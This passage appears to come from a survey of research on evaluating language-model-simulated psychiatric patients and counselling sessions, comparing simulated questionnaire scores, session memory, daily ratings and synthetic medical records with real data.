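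One of the students studies computer science. In week 3, a teaching assistant asks him how someone in his field can't handle a simple task. In week 5, his mind goes blank in a calculus class, and he tells the counsellor that he remembered the assistant's remark. He repeats it word for word, which is plausible for an insult. In week 10, he asks the same assistant for help and learns that the assistant once failed a course too. As with Nadia's lunch, the meaning of the remark changes although its wording does not. However, he did not connect the calculus class to the remark himself, because the program had supplied that connection.

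Gou checked whether such links appear in the conversations by looking for strings of characters that occur in only one of a student's events. Later sessions repeated 3.5% of these strings if the two events were linked and 1.1% if they weren't. The difference almost disappeared when Gou regenerated the sessions without telling the speakers about the links, so the order of events alone was not enough to make the speakers connect them.

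The students used words of distress such as "collapse" and "always" somewhat more often in weeks scripted as stressful, but the correlation was weak (0.15). It is easier to make a simulated patient mention a bad week than to make the patient sound more distressed during it.

Gou also traced the counsellor's quotations of 25 students. The counsellor presented 109 of these quotations as coming from an earlier session. Of the 109, 45 did match an earlier session. Another 45 matched something the student had said in the current session, so the most common error was attributing a remark to the wrong session. One matched the description of an event, and 18 (17%) matched nothing. Gou read the 18 and found paraphrases, summaries and the counsellor's own words, but no invented episodes.

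### When the client's life moves on

For the main test, Gou generated 50 new students and had several counsellor models see each of them for ten weekly sessions. The student brings a new event each week, and the counsellor learns of it only through the conversation. The counsellors are versions of one small model that differ only in their training data. In the table, an unsupported quotation is one the counsellor attributes to an earlier session but Gou's program cannot find in the student's history. The last column shows how much more often, in percentage points, the counsellor repeats details of earlier events that are linked to this week's event than details of earlier events that are not.

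| Training data | Unsupported quotations | Extra recall of linked events |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 5.8% | 0.4 |
| SMILE (single sessions) | 7.5% | 0.3 |
| CPsyCoun (single sessions) | 6.8% | 0.3 |
| MusPsy (several sessions) | 3.9% | 0.5 |
| Psy-Chronicle, links removed | 3.4% | 0.6 |
| Psy-Chronicle | 2.9% | 1.1 |

Gou calls the rates of unsupported quotations a lower bound, because a program that matches strings misses inventions that are worded differently. The 18 unmatched quotations suggest that it can also overcount, by treating an accurate paraphrase as an invention. The rates are more useful for comparing counsellors than for estimating how often they make things up. They also don't measure how often the client invents a memory, which a developer of simulated patients would need to know.

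Two people with psychology degrees compared 50 pairs of sessions without knowing which model had produced each one. The model trained with links correctly connected the week's event to an earlier one in 58% of its sessions, compared with 34% for the model trained without them. These judgments are stronger evidence than the string counts, although the judges checked the sessions against the same invented timelines. The clients also came from the same program as the training data, which favours both Psy-Chronicle models over the others.

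The advantage disappeared in a second test, in which the same clients attended six sessions and nothing happened to them in between. The models trained with and without links both averaged 4.72 out of 5 for basic quality. Because the clients' lives didn't change between sessions, this test could not measure whether a counsellor keeps up with such changes.

In this second test, the simulated clients' ratings of their own mood improved on average with all eight counsellors, including the one with no extra training. Positive feelings rose by 0.35 to 0.55 points on a five-point scale. Because the ratings improved whoever the counsellor was, they are a poor measure of a counsellor. MusPsy's main evaluation relies on the same kind of mood ratings by a simulated client.

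Gou then had the counsellors keep their own notes. The best model's notes left out 28% of what the client had said, and about 11% of the facts in them didn't match the client's account. A simulated patient that relied on similar notes could forget the cancelled lunch by the next session, or wrongly remember that Nadia cancelled it.

Counselling doesn't change the events of the semester. If a counsellor persuades a simulated student in week 5 to confide in a roommate, the events of week 6 stay as written. Gou chose the five patterns of stress for variety and did not estimate them from student data. Gou also acknowledges that the checks don't show whether the timelines are typical of real students.

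### Comparing with real repeated sessions

None of these evaluations compares a simulated patient's later sessions with a real patient's. AnnaAgent's answers agree with its stored file, DEPROFILE's interviews draw on other people's posts, and Psy-Chronicle's conversations follow its event list. MusPsy comes closest because its case reports describe how real clients changed from session to session, but the reports don't include full transcripts for comparing the dialogue. *PsychEval* (2026) uses one language model to score another's simulated clients on clinical symptom questionnaires and check whether their recovery is believable.

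Li and colleagues note that transcripts of repeated sessions with a depression score for each are rarely public, but transcripts without scores exist. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) analyses 1,610 real therapy sessions with 37 clients, an average of about 43 each. With that many sessions per client, researchers could count how often clients return to an earlier event, how often their second account differs from the first, and which subjects they never mention again. Comparing these counts with the same counts for a simulated patient would show whether the simulated patient remembers too much. Thirty-seven clients are too few, however, to show what share of patients recover or relapse.

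## Questionnaire scores and simulated populations

Even on a single day, a group of simulated patients can contain too many or too few ill people, although each patient is believable. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) asked language models to fill in the PHQ-8 as members of the US public and compared their scores with those from a national survey.

Keough described people by race (five categories), gender identity (four), income (three) and relationship status (two), which gives 120 combinations. Each description had two forms, a list of facts as a clinician might enter them and a first-person statement. Four low-cost models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7) each generated 30 sets of answers for each form of each description, or 28,800 sets in total. Keough instructed the models to give answers that were statistically likely for the described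 group in the US population.

The real scores came from the 2005 to 2018 data of NHANES, a government health survey of a nationally representative sample. Half of the simulated people were transgender, but NHANES has no question on gender identity, so Keough compared the survey only with the 14,400 sets of answers for simulated cisgender (non-transgender) people.

### Believable one at a time

DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, requires low mood or loss of interest for a diagnosis of major depression. Keough turned this into a check on PHQ-8 answers. If the total is 10 or more, at least one of the two items covering those symptoms should score 2 or 3. Nadia's total is 13 and she scored 2 on both, so she passes. Someone who scored 1 on both and 2 on the other six items would have a total of 14 and fail.

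Of the 9,590 sets of answers that reached 10, only 257 (2.68%) failed. To find out how many would fail by chance, Keough kept each total and redrew the individual answers according to how often the same model had given them for the same group. Of these redrawn sets, 10.4% failed. The models mostly avoided the implausible combination, except for GLM-4.7, which failed in 6.24% of cases, close to the 6.12% expected by chance.

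This is a narrow test of plausibility, since it covers two items and no clinician reviewed the answers. But it resembles how a reviewer would check simulated patients one by one, and 97% of the high scorers would pass.

### Too many people with mild symptoms

The same answers matched the survey poorly. Every group Keough could compare scored higher than in the survey, by 2.8 to 5.5 points on a scale of 0 to 24.

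| Group | Survey average | Excess | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 4.25 | 5.48 | 9.73 |
| Middle income | 3.12 | 3.15 | 6.27 |
| High income | 2.23 | 2.75 | 4.98 |
| White | 2.91 | 4.24 | 7.15 |
| Black | 3.24 | 3.77 | 7.01 |
| Hispanic | 3.15 | 3.96 | 7.11 |
| Asian | 2.16 | 3.92 | 6.08 |

People on low incomes average 4.25 in the survey. Adding the excess of 5.48 gives a simulated average of 9.73, just under the cut-off of 10 for further assessment. About two thirds of real adults on low incomes score 4 or less.

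Part of that excess arises because the comparison is with low-income adults in general, while the simulated people were also on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, which many people have because of a disability. Real adults with both a low income and Medicaid average 5.52, compared with 9.73 for the simulated people, which reduces the excess to 4.21.

Across all the cisgender answers, 18.2% reached the cut-off, compared with 7.5% of adults in the survey. A clinic that used the simulated scores to plan its staffing would expect almost two and a half times as many people to screen positive as it would using the survey rate.

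The models also put too many people in the middle of the scale. In the survey, 77% of adults scored 4 or less, 15% scored between 5 and 9, and about one in 170 scored 20 or more. Of the 14,400 simulated scores, 55% fell between 5 and 9 and none reached 20.

DeepSeek-V3's results show why the share above the cut-off is a poor test by itself. Only 9.4% of its simulated people scored 10 or higher, close to the real 7.5%. But its scores were 4.8 points too high on average, and 87% of them fell between 5 and 9, so almost nobody was well.

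### Racial gaps that shrink or reverse

In the survey, Black adults scored 0.33 points higher than White adults on average, and Hispanic adults scored 0.24 points higher. In the simulation, Black adults averaged 0.13 points lower than White adults and Hispanic adults 0.03 points lower, but neither gap was distinguishable from zero. Asian adults averaged 0.76 points lower than White adults in the survey and 1.07 points lower in the simulation, although the difference between these two gaps could be due to chance.

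The models' results for Black and White people differ in direction, which the average does not show. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 put Black people about 0.2 points higher than White people, which is the right direction but too small a gap. Gemini 3 Flash put them 0.4 points lower, and GLM-4.7 put them 0.6 points lower.

These gaps are far too small to notice in one patient, but researchers who study health disparities look for differences of this size across thousands of people. If they used simulated patients, they could miss a real disparity.

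Simulated transgender women averaged 10.1, compared with 7.4 for cisgender women, and simulated transgender men averaged 9.9, compared with 6.6 for cisgender men. Keough found no nationally representative US data on transgender people that would show whether gaps of this size are realistic.

### The same prompt, run twice

When Keough compared pairs of runs of the same model with the same prompt, the two scores fell into different severity bands in 35% of pairs with the list of facts and 32% with the first-person statement. More than half of these differences were between mild and moderate, so the scores in about one pair in five were on opposite sides of the cut-off.

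Whether this variation is a fault depends on what a run represents. Each prompt gave only a few demographic facts, so two runs could stand for two different people. Based on the survey shares above, two adults picked at random would fall into different bands about 38% of the time, so the simulated scores don't vary too much for a sample of people. The variation is a problem when a developer treats a run as one patient's score. If Nadia's record shows 9 after one run but would have shown 11 after another, her result depends on chance.

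One possible remedy is to set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. In a follow-up test on 12 of the 120 combinations, this cut GPT-4o-mini's band changes from 37% to under 2%, but GLM-4.7's only from 41% to 38%. Setting the temperature to zero can also hide uncertainty. In 15 of the 48 pairings of a model with a combination, at least a fifth of the scores had fallen on each side of the cut-off. At temperature zero, the scores in these cases fell on one side, so they no longer showed that the result had been close.

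A fuller profile may help more. *Developing Virtual Personas from User-Level Social Media Data* (2026) built profiles from the posting histories of Italian Reddit users who reported depression or anxiety, and had two models fill in the PHQ-9 repeatedly for each. Between 84% and 88% of the variation in total scores came from differences among the profiles, so little came from differences between runs. Scores on the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire, were less stable with one of the models.

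The PHQ-9 totals also correlated with a psychologist's ratings, at up to 0.98. But a correlation measures whether the same profiles score high or low on both measures, so it would be just as strong if every simulated score were five points too high. The study also compared the totals with a psychologist's judgment, not with questionnaires the Reddit users had filled in.

### Why subtracting a constant doesn't work

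A developer could not correct the simulated scores by subtracting the same amount from each, because the excess differs by income. The average excess across all cisgender people is 4.01 points. Subtracting it lowers the low-income average to 5.72, still above the real 4.25, and the high-income average to 0.97, below the real 2.23. The gap between the two groups remains 4.75 points, more than twice the real 2.02.

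Subtraction also leaves the scores bunched together. Scores of 5 to 9 become 1 to 5, but the most common score among real people is 0. No simulated person scored 20 or higher, so none would score above 15 after subtraction, and severely depressed people would still be missing.

Using a separate constant for each group has another problem, because the errors for income and gender don't simply add up. At high incomes, the models' scores are about 0.5 points higher for cisgender men than the sum of the separate effects predicts, and 0.4 points lower for transgender women. At middle incomes, the pattern reverses. These errors are small for any one patient but systematic across thousands. A developer could fit a constant to each of the 120 combinations for each model, but this would require real scores for every combination, and half of them have none.

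No constant changes which symptoms go together, either. For each group, Keough calculated the correlation between every pair of PHQ-8 items, then measured the distance between two groups' tables of correlations:

distance = √( sum over all entries of (correlation in group A − correlation in group B)² )

After matching for severity, the distance between simulated low- and high-income groups was 0.80, while the distance between shuffled groups rarely exceeded 0.19. The distance between simulated Black and White groups was 0.21, compared with 0.14 for shuffled groups. Subtracting a number from every total would not change these distances. However, Keough compared simulated groups only with one another, and real income groups may also differ in which symptoms go together, so the distances alone don't show how much of the simulated difference is wrong.

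### What the comparison depends on

The size of the excess depends on which population the models were meant to imitate. The instructions specified the US population but also called the simulated person a "Standardized Patient", and people who see a doctor score higher than the general public. Keough estimates from published figures that primary care patients average between 4.6 and 5.6. The simulated average of 7.0 is only 1.4 to 2.4 points higher. It is 5 points below the average in a study of people starting antidepressants, which admitted only those scoring 7 or more. The general population is the fairest comparison because the instructions specified it, but a model that answered as a clinic patient would not have been entirely wrong.

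The size of the excess also depends on which survey years are used for comparison. The average adult scored 2.98 in the years Keough used and 3.97 in 2021 to 2023. Against the later survey, the excess is about a point smaller in every group but doesn't disappear in any. Some of the rise may come from a change in method. Interviewers read the questions aloud until 2020, and people answered on a computer afterwards, which makes it easier to admit to symptoms.

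Keough collected the answers in December 2025 and January 2026 from four cheap models that a company might use to generate data in bulk. Stronger models might do better on averages. Keough makes no claim about whether simulated people vary enough, because a fixed description of four facts leaves out most of what makes real people differ. An earlier version of the paper, titled *PsychBench*, included a result on variation, but Keough withdrew it.

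Keough discusses a 2026 study by Villarreal-Zegarra and Bellido-Boza with a contrary finding. Their generated answers to the PHQ-8, PHQ-9 and GAD-7 had high internal consistency. The answers also had good factor structure, meaning that the items correlated as they should if they all measured the same underlying condition.

Keough ran a similar test within each group, using a measure of misfit where values below 0.08 are usually acceptable. Real respondents scored 0.04. With all four models pooled, the simulated groups scored 0.09 to 0.13. Separately, Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7 each passed in 9 of 12 groups, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini passed in none. The two studies may disagree partly because they used different models.

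High internal consistency is also weak evidence of realism. The usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, is

alpha = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

where K is the number of items. Suppose one simulated patient answers 1 to all nine PHQ-9 items, another answers 2 to all nine and a third answers 3. Each item then has the same variance, v, and the total has a variance of 81v, so alpha is 9/8 × (1 − 9/81) = 1. The consistency is perfect, although few real patients have every symptom equally often.

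Simulated employees show a milder form of this. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 language models the profiles of real people from a work survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. The models usually got the direction of relationships between variables right, but their answers were too consistent and used too little of the scale. The best model scored 0.81 on overall similarity to the human data, while a standard statistical formula fitted to other employees' answers scored 0.82.

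### The same answer to every item

*The Average Patient* tests whether simulated patients with the same total score differ from one another as real people do, which Keough's design could not test. It attributes the lack of variety to the model being told only how severe the depression is, so that it answers each item at the level typical of that severity. The example of the three uniform patients is similar. On the PHQ-9, the mild patient answers 1 to every item and scores 9, the moderate patient answers 2 and scores 18, and the severe patient answers 3 and scores 27.

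The 17 models in the study came fairly close to this. Their median totals were 12 for mild depression, 17 for moderate, 21 for moderately severe and 25 for severe. All but the last are above the questionnaire's own range for that label. The models' questionnaire answers were also uniform, like the study's interviews. When their totals were between 15 and 24, the models reported all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts at least 99% of the time, while about 50% to 60% of real people with the same totals reported all eight.

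The researchers express the limit in terms of information:

variety in the answers ≤ information in the profile + randomness in each answer

They measure all three in bits. A profile that gives one of four severity levels carries at most 2 bits, enough to distinguish four patients. The rest of the variety has to come from randomness, and the simulated patients had only 0.3 to 0.7 bits of it per item, compared with 1.2 to 1.5 for real people with the same totals. Raising the randomness made the patients more varied, but the way their symptoms occurred together became even less like that of real people.

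Letting a model reason before it answers fixes part of the problem. Three models put 49% to 57% of their totals in the correct band with little or no reasoning, and 87% to 99% with more. But models that reasoned still reported all nine symptoms in 87% to 99% of their answers, which a developer who checked only the totals would miss.

People who fake an illness don't make this mistake. In an earlier experiment, 39 uninjured students filled in a questionnaire on post-traumatic symptoms as if they had been injured, supposedly to get a tuition discount. They answered "not at all" 0.9 times as often as injured students with similar totals. When the 17 models played an injured student, each gave that answer at most 0.37 times as often. The human groups were small, but the difference is large. The students seem to have known that an injured person doesn't have every symptom.

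These faults carry over to programs trained on simulated data. The researchers trained a simple program to predict from the first eight PHQ-9 answers whether a person would report thoughts of death or self-harm. When trained on simulated patients, it predicted a 73% to 99% chance of such thoughts for real people with totals of 15 or more, but 39% to 58% of them reported any. Adjusting the predictions with data from 1,000 real people mostly corrected the probabilities, but only developers who have real data can do this.

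### Conversations with scores attached

The studies so far in this section generate answers or score conversations afterwards. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework*, instead generate the conversation and the scores together, for patients who may hide or exaggerate their symptoms. They start from recorded interviews that come with PHQ-8 scores, and four language model agents then produce each case:

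1. An assessor picks suitable questionnaires from a collection of 46.
2. An evaluator interviews the simulated patient, whose trust rises with empathy and whose stress rises under pressure. The evaluator keeps a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and asks probing questions when it passes a threshold.
3. The patient fills in a self-rating, and the evaluator separately fills in a clinician's rating.
4. A diagnostician reads everything and writes a diagnosis.

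If Nadia were hiding her symptoms, she might score 6 on her self-rating and 12 on the evaluator's, and in the transcript she would say she was just busy. Because the profile records that she is concealing symptoms, a researcher can test whether an assessment program detects this. Few real datasets contain all this information for the same person.

Zhang and colleagues validated each of the 377 cases mainly against its own profile. They report that the diagnostician named the right condition in 86.8% of cases and the right severity in 76.2%, but their breakdown by condition implies lower figures. Multiplying the number of cases of each condition by the share identified correctly gives about 131 of 189 (69%) for condition, and the same calculation gives 100 of 150 (67%) for severity. Only 41% of the healthy people were classified as healthy. The researchers describe this as safe caution, but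 it means that many healthy people in the dataset have a diagnosis.

The profiles are also partly synthetic. The original interviews had depression scores but no labels for anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, so a language model generated those labels. Agreement with them shows that one model recovered labels that another had generated.

Fifty people with a background in psychology or psychiatry rated the interviews 4.13 out of 5 on average, about the same as interviews GPT-5.2 wrote without the four agents (4.19). Their ratings of how dishonest the patient seemed in short excerpts correlated only weakly with the evaluator's suspicion score (0.29). The score worked much better for the simpler task of separating excerpts the raters found reliable from those they did not.

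None of these tests compares the link between conversation and score in simulated patients with the same link in real patients. To make that comparison, researchers would need to know how often people conceal symptoms and by how many points this lowers their self-rating relative to a clinician's. Zhang and colleagues set the share of dishonest patients at half in the sample used for the ratings.

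### Answers guided by diagnostic manuals

In *Knowledge-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Zero-Shot Psychiatric Data*, Jakobsen, Gautam and colleagues (2026) aimed to produce questionnaire data without access to any patient's records, and compared their output with real people's answers. For each simulated person, their program draws an age, a sex, a likely severity and a style of answering. Before each question, it looks up relevant passages in DSM-5 or ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, and adds them to the prompt along with the person's earlier answers. Mistral 7B, a small open model, then answers on a scale from 0 to 4.

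The researchers compared the results with 564 adults' answers to six anxiety questionnaires. One measure was the difference between the simulated and real shares of each answer, where 0 is a perfect match. For generalised anxiety, Mistral scored 0.173 without the manuals, almost the same as random answers (0.174). With ICD-10, its score improved to 0.138. CTGAN, a neural network trained on the real answers, scored 0.017.

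The manuals helped in most of the comparisons, but their usefulness is limited because they describe the symptoms of a disorder without including how many people would answer "occasionally" to a particular question.

On a second measure, how strongly pairs of answers go together, the version with both manuals had the lowest error of all methods for separation anxiety (0.148) and social anxiety (0.163). Beating the trained network, CTGAN, on this measure means little for separation anxiety, because CTGAN's error (0.205) was almost the same as that of random answers (0.206), which have no relationship to one another. For specific phobia, random answers had a lower error (0.180) than every version with manuals (0.254 to 0.267), although Jakobsen and colleagues write that those versions beat random answers throughout.

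The main advantage is privacy, because the program is never given a patient's data. Between 42% and 88% of the rows generated by TVAE, another network trained on the real answers, exactly matched a real person's row. But Jakobsen and colleagues generated each of the six questionnaires separately, so no simulated person has scores for two disorders, although anxiety disorders often occur together. They also used only the participants' first assessment, so it is unclear whether the method could produce a believable second score for the same person.

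## Daily ratings and medical records over time

A person's second score has to be consistent with the first and with what happened in between. Nadia's energy should usually drop after a bad night, and her clinic shouldn't record a refill before the first prescription. Researchers have tested language models on both end-of-day ratings and medical records that span years.

### Six working days

The closest thing to a test of simulated daily ratings involves employees, not patients. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (Vaid and Whillans, 2026) introduces PsyDyBench, which follows 300 simulated employees through six working days. At the end of each day, every employee rates their engagement with work, creativity, trust in the team, and psychological safety, or confidence that colleagues will tolerate risks such as admitting a mistake.

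Vaid and Whillans took the employees' starting values from research on people. They drew five personality traits for each employee from published averages, then used published coefficients to turn the traits into a usual level for each state. A conscientious employee, for example, tends to have a higher usual level of engagement. They then divided the spread of each state between people and days:

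spread between people = total spread × √ICC

spread between one person's days = total spread × √(1 − ICC)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance that comes from differences among people. For these states it is about 0.75. If the total standard deviation is 1 point, employees' usual levels have a standard deviation of 0.87, and one employee's daily ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5.

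A single model wrote a portrait of each employee and an account of each day. Thirty-six other models or versions then read the same portraits and accounts and answered as the employee would at 5:30 p.m. Thirty-four completed all the ratings.

A series of ratings can have the right average and the right amount of variation but still be wrong. The example below shows Nadia's sleep over six nights and two invented series of energy ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

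| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours slept | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Energy, series A | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Energy, series B | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 |

Both series contain the same six numbers in a different order. The within-person correlation measures how closely energy follows sleep once we subtract Nadia's own average from each value. In series A it is 0.90, which is higher than is usual in real diaries. In series B it is zero, so Nadia's sleep doesn't explain the changes in her energy.

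The simulated employees were closer to series B. The correlation between what happened on a day and how the employee rated it was near 0.05, while published studies of people report 0.20 to 0.70. Squaring these correlations shows that one influence accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in the simulated employees' ratings and 4% to 49% in people's. The models still got the direction of these effects right in 72.6% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

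The models did better on the links between personality and average ratings, getting the direction right in 84.3% of cases. But Vaid and Whillans calculated each employee's usual level from the traits and then put that level in the prompt, so a model that repeated the number every day would get most of the links right. This may be why Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, got every direction right, while GPT-5.5 got only 80% right.

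The prompt also contained each employee's usual range. This makes another good result less surprising: 26 of the 34 models had a realistic balance of variation between people and between days. The main thing the models had to infer was how much a particular day should matter, and they fell short on this.

Vaid and Whillans suspect that a model reports the average reaction to such a day, which is milder than one person's reaction. Models that rated the same account twice gave almost the same answer (reliability of 0.97). When the researchers removed the usual level from the prompt, the models got the direction of daily effects right more often (77%, up from 71%), but the correlation didn't increase.

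The accounts of each day may also partly explain the low correlation. If the model that wrote them made bad days sound only slightly bad, every other model read the same softened account. That could explain why the correlation was low for models of all sizes, but so could a general weakness of language models. Researchers could test the two explanations by having several models, or people, write the accounts.

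A third explanation is the choice of states, since trust in a team changes little from day to day. Vaid and Whillans therefore tried exhaustion, fatigue and flow (absorption in a task), for which more than half the variation is within a person rather than between people. Correlations rose from 0.023, about what chance would produce in this sample, to between 0.058 and 0.075. Vaid and Whillans consider the new correlations realistic in size, but even the highest is well below 0.20, the bottom of their human range. A small within-person share of variation also doesn't lower a correlation by itself, although a coarse rating scale is more likely to miss small changes.

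PsyDyBench is limited as evidence about psychiatric patients because it measures workplace states, not symptoms, and its human figures come from published studies of other people rather than a matched group. It also spans only six days, less than half the two weeks a PHQ-9 covers, which Vaid and Whillans consider too short to estimate how much of one day's state carries over to the next. The prompts didn't include earlier ratings, so a bad Tuesday could affect Wednesday's rating only through the text about Wednesday.

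### Real symptom diaries

Psychologists already collect the data for a psychiatric version of this test. *DTVEM-RE* (2026), a paper on statistical methods for diaries, describes a public dataset from 40 outpatients with generalised anxiety disorder, major depression or both. The patients rated 28 feelings and anxiety symptoms from 0 to 100, four times a day for about 30 days. The median patient completed 113 entries.

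*LENS* (Xu, Pillai and colleagues, 2025) used a larger set of data from a 90-day study of people with major depression. Three times a day, participants rated 14 items adapted from depression and anxiety questionnaires. The 258 people in the final dataset completed 50,957 entries, or about 198 each.

Apparently no published study has compared symptom diaries generated by a language model with real ones like these. Xu and colleagues trained a model to describe a person's symptoms from phone and watch data collected in the four hours before a diary entry. Thirteen mental health professionals judged the descriptions comprehensive and clinically meaningful, but the symptoms and their timing came from the participants rather than the model.

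With a hundred or more entries per person, researchers could estimate the carry-over that six days cannot show:

next rating − usual level = carry-over × (this rating − usual level) + new influences

If Nadia's low mood is 20 points above its usual level in the morning and the carry-over is 0.5, it should be about 10 points above at the next entry and 5 at the one after, unless something new happens. A carry-over of zero would mean that her mood at one entry had no effect on the next, while one close to 1 would mean that a bad morning affected her for days. Researchers could calculate the carry-over for real and simulated patients and compare the whole range of values, since people differ in how fast they recover. The public diaries may be in some models' training data, so the LENS diaries, which researchers have to apply for, would make a safer test.

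The closest psychiatric study, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), instead tests whether simulated students with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) stay the same over time. In one part, five psychologists rated the severity of ADHD in 20 generated accounts of a working day, and their ratings agreed closely with those of language models (0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement). According to the paper, this doesn't validate the simulated students against people with ADHD. A realistic diary would also need to vary from day to day, because a real student with ADHD has better and worse days.

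*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested models over a longer period, using a study that interviewed the same Americans in six waves between 1986 and 2019. The models read a person's answers from earlier waves and predicted their answers for 2019. Larger models predicted better, but they improved more slowly with size than on most of the paper's opinion and behaviour tasks. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for the strongest current models. The slow improvement is consistent with PsyDyBench, where larger models were no more realistic in how much a person varied from day to day.

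### Reading a real person's data

Models also struggle to infer how a real person feels from daily records. *BALMS* (Wu, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five language models could predict a person's own ratings of mood, stress or anxiety from phone and wearable data, such as sleep, steps and heart rate. The mood data covered 782 students over 28 days, the stress data covered 16 people over five months, and the anxiety data covered 497 students over several years.

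Wu and colleagues tested each model with four ways of handling the data. One put the daily figures in the prompt, two retrieved relevant days from a memory, and one let the model write code to analyse the figures. They ran each combination with and without written reasoning, for a total of 40 results per dataset. The errors below are average distances from the person's own rating, so lower is better.

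| | Mood | Stress | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error when always guessing the average | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Lowest error from a language model | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Results better than guessing the average | 9 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The comparison somewhat favours the average, which comes from scores in the same dataset, while the models had no training on those scores. Even so, a model given weeks of someone's sleep and movement data usually predicted worse than guessing that average every time. As the number of days grew, the version with all the figures in its prompt got worse, while one that retrieved only similar days improved.

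Li and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested five assessment programs on text from simulated counselling sessions. None of the programs estimated the change between sessions better than a guess of no change, and they detected at most 40% of the times a client crossed the screening cut-off.

These tests measure how well a model infers a person's state, and a model that does this poorly could still be a good simulator. A simulator can decide first that Nadia is anxious this week and then invent a week to match, while an assessment program has to identify anxiety when her short sleep could have many other causes. Li and colleagues used this advantage when they gave their simulated clients real sequences of scores to act out. PsyDyBench's models had to infer and simulate at once, since they received an account of a day and had to produce the rating that followed from it.

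### Records written by rules and records learned from data

Programs were generating medical records before language models existed. Aghaee and colleagues describe Synthea, an early example from 2018, as a set of scripts for diseases and clinic procedures that together simulate a patient's whole life. It produces a structured record with fields such as diagnoses and treatments. For a patient like Nadia, a hypothetical script might give three in ten newly depressed patients a prescription within a month, schedule a refill every 30 days, and end treatment with the same probability after each refill.

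Such a script cannot put a refill before its prescription, and anyone can read it to find out why a simulated patient stopped treatment. But the records contain only the patterns that someone wrote into the rules. If real patients often stop taking their tablets after losing a job, and no rule links the two, simulated patients will do so only by coincidence.

SynTEG, which followed in 2021, is a neural network that learns from real records instead and generates sequences of diagnoses over time. It can pick up connections that no programmer thought of, but it needs access to real patients' records, and nobody can read its rules as they can read a script. A learned generator may also memorise individual people's data, as one of the questionnaire generators in the previous section did.

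Developers of learned generators check them by training on synthetic data and testing on real data. A comparison for depression could work like this:

1. Set aside the records of some real patients.
2. Train the generator on the remaining real records and have it produce synthetic ones.
3. Train a program on the synthetic records to predict, for example, which patients will go into hospital within a year.
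4. Train an identical program on the real records from step 2.
5. Test both programs on the patients from step 1.

Suppose the program trained on real records gives a patient who went into hospital a higher risk than one who didn't in 80% of pairs. If the program trained on synthetic records does so in 77% of pairs, the synthetic records have kept most of the information needed for this prediction, whereas a result of 50% would mean they have kept none of it.

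The test is more demanding than asking a doctor whether a record looks right, because patterns in the synthetic records have to hold for people the generator has never seen. But passing doesn't prove the whole record is faithful. If earlier admissions predict later ones well enough, the prescription dates could be nonsense without affecting the result. A generator that copied its training patients would also score very well, so developers need a separate check for copying.

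Language models can write the prose in a record that Synthea's codes leave out. *Almost Clinical* (Sharoff, Baker and colleagues, 2026) examined synthetic mental health assessments, letters, referrals and care plans. The texts were coherent and used the right terminology, but they were too vague clinically and contained errors about medication and diagnostic procedures. Those errors matter more than awkward wording if a researcher wants to study treatment.

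*Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) created 1,268 patients with 5,602 visits from public teaching material and traced every diagnosis and date relation to its source. In a blinded review, physicians distinguished the records from real charts 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the charts look real, but little evidence that the patients as a group have realistic illnesses, because authors choose teaching cases to illustrate a point rather than to represent a population. Similarly, psychiatrists' inability to pick out PARRY's transcripts was evidence that the transcripts looked real, but little evidence that PARRY simulated the illness accurately.

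### SynthAgent's five agents

Aghaee and colleagues offered SynthAgent as an advance on psychiatric simulators that, in their view, had realistic dialogue but not faithful data over time. It simulates people with obesity, some of whom also have depression, an anxiety disorder, social phobia or binge eating disorder. Five agents, each a language model with its own task, work on every patient in turn:

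1. The summariser draws a demographic profile and a condition according to published rates. It finds the best match among 10 participants in NHANES, the US health survey, and the three best matches among 20 patients' insurance claims. It condenses these into a blueprint.
2. The generator turns the blueprint into a full profile with symptoms, laboratory values, treatments, personality scores and a timeline of several years.
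3. The augmenter adds details from published case reports. The system retrieves ten reports for each condition and drops those about patients of a different age or sex.
4. The evaluator looks for contradictions, such as a treatment that starts before the diagnosis, and grades each as major, moderate or minor.
5. The refiner corrects those faults and leaves the rest of the profile alone.

The underlying data include 12 rounds of NHANES and the claims of 70,000 people who had at least one obesity-related claim in a ten-year period. Claims record diagnoses, procedures and medication with real dates, which is the kind of information a simulator of illness over time needs.

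But very little of the claims data reaches the simulated patients. The summariser chooses from 20 claims histories rather than 70,000. It made 90 choices for the 30 blueprints in the evaluation, so each history was used for four or five patients on average. The generator receives only short summaries of the chosen histories. The published rates help SynthAgent start with a realistic share of depressed patients, but no step makes the shares who later recover, relapse or stop treatment match the claims data.

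### Marks from GPT-4o

To compare language models, Aghaee and colleagues kept the 30 blueprints fixed and had each of four models play the other four agents, which produced 120 patients. GPT-4o then scored every profile, starting from 100 and deducting points for missing information, contradictions and medical implausibility.

| | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
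| Overall | 76.27 | 76.17 | 71.17 | 67.83 |
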